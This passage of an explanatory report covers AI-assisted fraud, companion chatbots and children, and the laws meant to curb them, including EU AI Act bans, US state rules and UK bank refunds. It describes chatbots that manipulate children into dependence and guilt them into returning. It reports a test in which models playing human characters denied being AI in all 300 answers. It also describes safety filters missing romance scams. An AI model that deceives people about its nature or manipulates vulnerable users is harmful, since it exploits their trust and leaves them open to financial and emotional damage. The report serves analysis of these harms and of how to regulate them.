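OpenAI's and Google's filters look for abuse and other harmful speech, so their failure to detect fraud is unsurprising. Llama Guard did well on tax scams, where the messages contain threats and urgent demands. The filters raised few flags on romance-baiting scams, and all were mistakes, such as classifying an affectionate joke as harassment. The conversations ran to hundreds of messages, which gave the filters many chances to make such errors.

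In the first invented case, the chatbot asks the widower about his garden on Monday. A week later it mentions a good investment, and later still it suggests that he try a small sum and not worry his son about it. A real friend might write any of these messages. The warning sign is the sequence, in which quick intimacy leads to money and then to secrecy. Even the full conversation may not show that this is a scam, because nothing in it proves that the woman does not exist or that the investment platform is fake.

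Gressel and colleagues therefore recommend software that analyses how a conversation develops over time. It could catch more fraud, but it would have to store and examine long private conversations, and it would flag some real couples who discuss money. It would also miss part of many scams, because gangs move their targets between services and often leave the final request to a human. Newer filters may do better than the three in this test, but they would still have these problems.

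### Controlling who can reach a person

Telephone networks can make it harder to fake a caller's number, such as a bank's. In the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature and rates its confidence that the caller may use the number. The recipient's company checks the signature and can label or block a suspicious call. Older equipment can't carry the signature, so some legitimate calls arrive without one. A valid signature also doesn't show that the caller is honest, because a fraudster can rent a real number. Someone using a cloned voice can still get through from an unfamiliar number.

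Social media companies can limit who contacts children. Instagram's accounts for teenagers, introduced in 2024, accept private messages only from people the teenager follows or is already connected to. This restriction would make it harder for the adult in the second invented case to message the girl on Instagram. It would not help if she had registered as an adult, or if the offender was a classmate she already followed.

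Such protections depend on knowing who is a child, and asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer truthfully. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate from people's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that software that estimates age from a face was wrong by about three years on average on a large set of photographs. A service that uses such software to exclude nearly all 17-year-olds will therefore have to ask many people in their early twenties for further proof of age.

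Identity documents are more accurate but create a privacy risk. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

Character.AI went further than most services when it banned under-18s from open-ended chats. A ban removes the risk of dependence on that service if the age check works, but it takes away any comfort or useful advice the chatbot gave. Some children will move to a service with weaker rules. Limits on romantic role-play, session length or messages that urge a child to return would preserve more of the benefits, though they would be harder to enforce.

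### Do AI labels reduce persuasion?

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some that it came from an AI, others that it came from a human expert, and the rest nothing. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

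Telling people the persuader's aim may work better. People were less persuaded when they knew a chatbot was trying to change their minds (see the first section). But in the e-book experiment, a warning combined with "Sponsored" labels did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence.

Labelling messages as AI-written might matter more in a romance scam than in an argument about college sports, which can be just as good if a machine wrote it. A widower who read the label would learn that the woman he believes he has met does not exist. Nobody has tested this on real victims, and criminals have no reason to label their messages.

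They can also instruct a model to deny that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues had three commercial models play a human character and asked each one five simple questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

The researchers suggest that users could test whether a correspondent is human by setting a task that people do better than language models. Such tasks become outdated quickly as models improve, and a correspondent who passes could still be a scammer, because scam compounds already employ thousands of people.

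Labels are also of limited use on companion apps, because users generally know they are talking to software and many become attached to it anyway. A reminder may correct a child's mistaken belief that the character is a person, but it does not stop a chatbot from making the child feel guilty for leaving.

### Delaying and checking payments

Banks can interrupt a fraud even if every earlier safeguard has failed, for example by holding a suspicious payment for hours or days. The delay gives the customer time to calm down, talk to someone or discover the lie. It is likely to work best against scams that depend on panic, such as a call from a supposed grandchild in jail. A victim of romance baiting may have trusted the scammer for months and may just wait for the delay to end.

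Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its software detects 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments. The bank would hold 160 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones, or about 31 honest payments for every fraud. A day's wait is a small nuisance for most customers, but someone buying a house could lose the purchase. Banks can reduce this disruption by delaying only large payments to new recipients.

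Confirmation of payee, which Britain's largest banks introduced in 2020, checks whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. For example, a customer who believes they are paying the tax office sees a warning before paying if the account belongs to a private individual. The check fails if the criminal has an account in a plausible name or has given the victim an excuse for the mismatch in advance. It also does little when a victim first sends money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, because the names match.

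British losses to scams in which people authorised the payment rose from £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021, then fell to £451 million in 2024, according to the trade body UK Finance. These figures do not show how much the check has helped, because banks introduced other measures in those years and criminals changed their methods.

Bank staff can also question a customer who makes an unusual withdrawal. AARP developed the BankSafe course to train them, and Virginia Tech evaluated it in a six-month pilot. Employees who had taken the course reported saving customers 16 times as much money as those who had not. The figure is encouraging but imprecise, because staff reported the savings themselves and a few large cases could account for much of the difference.

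Some banks and brokers let customers name a trusted contact, such as a daughter or friend, whom staff may call if they suspect fraud. The contact does not gain control of the account. Calling the contact can break the isolation that many scams depend on, but it reveals private financial matters, and the contact is sometimes the one stealing the money. Asking customers to choose a contact while they are well respects their independence more than letting the bank decide later whom to call.

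Payment checks offer little protection against sexual blackmail or violence. Instagram can blur nude images in private messages and ask teenagers to reconsider before they send one. The warning may stop a child from sending an offender a real image, but it can't prevent blackmail with a fabricated one. There is often no checkpoint comparable to a bank transfer before an act of violence, so prevention depends heavily on whether a friend, relative or service notices a specific threat and reports it.

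### Training and timely warnings

Training reduces some kinds of fraud in experiments, but the gains can be small. Jeremy Burke and colleagues (2022) found that short online lessons about investment fraud made people less interested in fraudulent offers. The effect lasted at least six months if participants received a reminder after three. Participants judged invented offers, so the study does not show how much money the lessons would save.

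Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from training in a workplace. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training after clicking on a bad link had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received none. Many closed the training page almost at once. The experiment did not test retired people or long conversations, but it gives little reason to expect an occasional leaflet or video to protect someone from a patient scammer.

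A warning during a conversation reaches people when they need it. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulative messages but complied less after a well-timed warning. Google has built similar warnings into some of its phones. If the user turns the feature on, the phone checks calls for signs of a scam and sounds an alert when it detects them. The analysis stays on the device, which reduces the loss of privacy, though the software also processes the other caller's words.

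Frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore the warnings. A scammer who has already won someone's trust can also predict the warning and explain it away. A warning may be more useful if it suggests an easy step, such as hanging up and calling the bank or grandchild on a number the person already has. That advice works equally well against a human impostor and a cloned voice, so the person does not have to work out which is calling.

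## Laws and enforcement

Fraud, blackmail and the sexual abuse of children are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. Newer rules mostly apply to companies that build chatbots, run platforms, carry phone calls or move money. Police often can't reach the offender, and a companion chatbot can harm a child without anyone committing a crime.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act concern manipulation, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

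The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), protects people of any age. A regulator has to establish four things:

1. Someone put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.
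4. That choice caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than systems that use the techniques in step 2. It still applies only if the system distorts the person's behaviour and makes significant harm likely. But the regulator does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to make one.

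The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets both bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. In the Commission's reading, manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react. If the manipulation is highly tailored, they can consider its effect on a specific person instead, so a small average effect would not rule out a breach.

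Loneliness and grievances do not count as vulnerabilities under the second ban, because anyone can experience them, but exploiting them may breach the first ban. Temporary unemployment can count, so the 22-year-old in the third invented case might qualify as vulnerable because of his unemployment, though not because of his anger about it.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of the European Commission's examples, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

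### Applying Article 5 to a companion chatbot and a scammer

Suppose two of the invented victims live in the EU. One is the 13-year-old boy whose companion chatbot plays his girlfriend and sends messages saying she misses him. The other is the 74-year-old widower whom a gang's chatbot, posing as a woman, persuades to invest.

| Question | Companion chatbot | Scam gang |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply? | Yes, because the company offers the product in the EU | Yes, even if the gang is in Cambodia, because the widower receives the messages in the EU |
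| What is the technique or vulnerability? | A child's tendency to form attachments | A false identity and a fake investment |
| Does it distort behaviour? | Probably, if he gives up friends or sleep to keep chatting | Yes, because he would not pay if he knew the truth |
| Is significant harm likely? | Disputed | Yes, if he risks his savings |

The case against the companion company depends mainly on harm. The guidelines give a similar example, in which a system imitates human emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in children. Under the same guidelines, a companion can be appealing and engaging without breaking the law if serious harm or dependence is unlikely. A regulator could show which description fits by using the company's own records, such as those on how long children stay online and whether staff knew that the messages kept them there.

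The company could reply that the boy was already lonely. Under the guidelines, it is not responsible for harm from outside causes it could not foresee or control. It could also point to its precautions and the lack of experiments on children. The messages saying that the girlfriend misses him would probably be hardest to defend, because their main purpose is to bring him back to the app.

The scam is a much clearer breach, but the Act would do little about it. The Act exempts private use, which under the guidelines does not include crime, so the gang faces the same maximum fine as a company, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But nobody can collect a fine from people whose names and location are unknown, and fraud already carries a prison sentence.

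The developer of the language model a scam gang uses is easier to find than the gang. The developer's liability depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. The developer of a general assistant with working safeguards would probably avoid liability, while a company that sold chat software designed for romance scams would not.

Fines are also less threatening to small firms, because their maximum is the lower of the two figures. A companion app with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls the enforcement system highly fragmented because each country has its own authorities.

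### Disclosure and the most capable models

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are not human, and those who use AI to make deepfakes have had to label them. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking these rules, without having to prove any harm. The rules should stop legitimate companies from passing off their chatbots as people.

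The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions personalised targeting and long conversations.

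OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. OpenAI's signature may explain why its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation even though its *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion. Developers that did not sign must meet the same legal duties in another way. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for neglecting these duties, and it does not have to identify a victim. But the duties do not cover smaller models, including many that a gang could modify and run itself.

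### The ban on "nudification" apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. Unlike the bans on manipulation, it does not require proof of significant harm. The maximum fine is the same for both (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

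A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended to make such images, or a general system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with it. A user breaks it only by making the images deliberately. The rule on adults covers realistic images of identifiable people, not cartoons or invented people. The rule on child abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images, with exceptions for purposes such as police work and authorised safety testing.

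The EU ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent could reduce the supply of tools for blackmailing teenagers with fabricated images, though modified open models will remain available. It is too early to measure the ban's effect. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

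### Protecting children in the United States and Britain

The United States has no general federal law on companion chatbots, so states have written their own. The table compares the main American rules with Britain's Online Safety Act.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the enforcer must prove | Maximum penalty or remedy | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A breach and, in a private lawsuit, an injury it caused | In a private lawsuit, actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Customer service bots and most video game characters |
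| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | No suicide protocol, or missing reminders that the companion is not human | $15,000 a day | Special protections for children, and private lawsuits |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (individuals) | Anyone who publishes or threatens to publish intimate images, real or fake | Knowing publication without consent or, for images of children, an intent such as humiliation; or a deliberate threat | Three years in prison if the victim is a child | Making a fake without publishing it or threatening to |
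| TAKE IT DOWN Act (platforms) | Public platforms for users' content | Failure to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Civil penalties sought by the FTC | Email services, and sites that mainly publish their own material |
| Online Safety Act | Social media, search and pornography services | Failure to assess risks or protect users as the Act requires | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Some private chatbots |

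The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a child, they must repeat the disclosure and suggest a break at least every three hours, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images. From July 2027, they must report each year on how they handle suicidal users.

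The law does not forbid chatbots from flattering children or making them feel guilty for leaving. An early draft restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but lawmakers removed that restriction. The right to sue could matter more than the reminders. If a court found one violation for each of 10,000 injured children, the company would owe at least $10 million.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires similar reminders for users of all ages. In June 2026 the state's legislature passed a stricter bill that would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's approval at that point.

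In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed a similar ban at the federal level. It would also require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and would allow fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage children towards sexual conduct or suicide. By the summer of 2026, Congress had not enacted the bill and was considering several alternatives. The House passed a package of online safety bills in June, but the Senate had different versions, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

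President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act into federal law in May 2025. Under the Act, threatening a child with a fabricated intimate image, as blackmailers do, is a crime in itself, with up to 30 months in prison. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. Critics worry that this deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking the complaint.

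The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special law on chatbots. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

Making a realistic sexual image of a child is a crime in Britain even if AI generates it. In October 2024 a court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for making such images and for other offences, including encouraging the rape of children. Crime and policing legislation that the government introduced in 2025 also targets AI models designed to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new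 offences for nudification tools.

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly to regulate companies whose services let users share content or search the web. A private conversation with a chatbot may involve neither. This gap became obvious in January 2026, when the regulator Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, had made of real people. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images on the separate Grok app. The following month, the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would still not cover a chatbot that makes a child dependent on it without producing anything illegal.

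### Laws against fraud

Fraud laws punish the scammer, and newer rules also place duties on the businesses that a scam passes through.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the enforcer or victim must prove | Penalty or remedy | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI voices | Callers | An automated call used an artificial voice without the recipient's consent | $500 per call in a private lawsuit, up to $1,500 if deliberate, as well as government fines | Text messages, and human callers using their own voices |
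| FTC impersonation rule | Anyone posing as a business or government body | A significant false claim to be, or to represent, that organisation | Over $50,000 per violation, and refunds for victims | Fake relatives and romantic partners |
| UK reimbursement rules | Banks and payment firms | A scammer tricked the customer into making a covered payment | A refund of up to £85,000 | Payments abroad, by card or to the customer's own account |
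| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Businesses in sectors that the government designates | Failure to take reasonable steps against scams | About A$53 million, or more for large firms | Losses that no designated business could reasonably have prevented |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under an existing law on automated calls. The ruling closed a possible loophole but did not make voice cloning illegal. Its effect became less certain in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of that law. The FCC's best-known penalty for an AI voice relied on a different rule, which restricts faking a caller's number. The agency fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million under that rule for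 calls that imitated President Biden.

The FTC's impersonation rule took effect in April 2024. In its first year, the agency brought five cases under the rule and shut down 13 websites that were impersonating the FTC. That is very little enforcement compared with the $2.95 billion that Americans reported losing to impostors in 2024. The rule would cover a caller who pretends to be from a victim's bank, but not a chatbot that pretends to be a romantic interest. In 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals.

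Victims have recovered far more money under Britain's approach. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, victims got back about £112 million in the first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rules covered. In 2023, before the rules, banks returned 62% of losses to such scams, though that figure covers a wider range of cases.

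Reimbursement does not mean that fewer people fall for scams. UK Finance reported that cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. The refunds also exclude investment scams that run through the victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange.

Australia passed its scam prevention framework in February 2025. Businesses have duties under it only after the government designates their sector, and the government named banks, telephone companies and digital platforms as the first candidates. To get a refund, victims have to show that a business failed in its duties. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before the framework was passed.

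### Laws against extremism

Laws on terrorist material mainly aim to stop its spread. In the EU, a platform must remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from an authority, and persistent failure can cost it 4% of its worldwide turnover. The authority has to show that the content is terrorist and that the platform made it available to the public. In Britain, platforms have duties under the Online Safety Act, and people who encourage terrorism in public can go to prison.

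These laws are hard to apply to a chatbot's private replies. If a chatbot tells the 22-year-old that he lost his job because of an ethnic group, there is no public post to remove. It is also unclear who has committed an offence, since a chatbot can't be prosecuted and its developer may not know what it wrote. The EU's ban on manipulation could apply, because the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards violent extremism. A regulator would still need evidence of likely harm and access to the conversation.

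Jonathan Hall, the British reviewer of terrorism laws, has suggested that the government consider making it a crime to create or possess a program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. Police could then act against the maker of a recruiting chatbot before it had recruited anyone, and could use its system prompt as evidence of its purpose. The offence would be difficult to define without covering researchers who build such a chatbot to test safeguards. It would not cover a general assistant that agrees with an angry user, because nobody designed the assistant to stir up hatred.

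### Should developers be liable?

Supporters of developer liability argue that a company can fix a dangerous product for everyone, while the offender may be impossible to find. They add that without liability, the company profits from the product while its users suffer the harm. Opponents reply that a general tool has many lawful uses and that the offender chose to misuse it. They also fear that only large companies could afford the legal risk, and argue that developers of open models could not control how others use their models.

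This dispute is easier to settle for companion chatbots than for scams. If a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, the company designed and sold the product that caused the harm, and no outside criminal misused it. A scammer who asks for a friendly message hides his purpose from the developer. It seems reasonable to hold companies responsible for dangers they could foresee and reduce, which is broadly the test in the EU's rules on manipulation and nudification.

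From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products cover software. Victims can claim compensation for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the company was careless. They can't claim for purely financial losses, so the rules may help the family of an injured child but not a pensioner who lost his savings.

Banks and social media companies argue about who should pay for fraud. British banks pay for refunds, although UK Finance traced about 70% of cases in 2024 to online sources. Platforms can answer that they never handle the money. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it should reimburse banks that had refunded the victims.

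### Free speech and age checks

American companies argue that the Constitution protects both what a chatbot writes and the public's right to read it. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, the judge declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and the case settled before a higher court reviewed the question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, joined industry groups in opposing an earlier version of SB 243, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A vague ban on harmful conversation could lead companies to block discussions of sexuality or suicide that some teenagers need.

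Supporters of regulation reply that laws can target a product's design instead of the views it expresses. For example, a limit on messages that urge a child to return to a chatbot would still let the chatbot discuss any subject. Such rules are more likely to survive a challenge in American courts than bans on particular topics, though judges may still see some design choices as speech.

Special rules for children also require companies to know which users are children. SB 243 applies its extra protections only when the operator knows a user's age, which gives the operator a reason not to find out. Mandatory age checks would remove that incentive, but adults would have to give up some privacy. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans, and recommends parental controls and narrower safeguards. But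 parental controls only help children whose parents use them. A sensible compromise would be to require strict age checks for sexual role-play and similar services, and safer default settings elsewhere.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state bills to exempt some of their main products. For instance, a definition limited to companion apps could exclude a general assistant that a child uses in the same way.

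### Criminals beyond the law's reach

Many scammers work in places where local authorities can't or won't arrest them, and some extremists and blackmailers hide behind false accounts. Critics therefore say that new AI laws burden honest companies while criminals ignore the rules. This is largely true of disclosure rules, but less true of rules for banks, platforms and telephone companies, because a criminal abroad still needs their services to reach a victim or collect the money.

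International cases can also succeed when governments cooperate. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on his network. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. The case targeted only one network, and journalists have continued to find new compounds elsewhere in the region.
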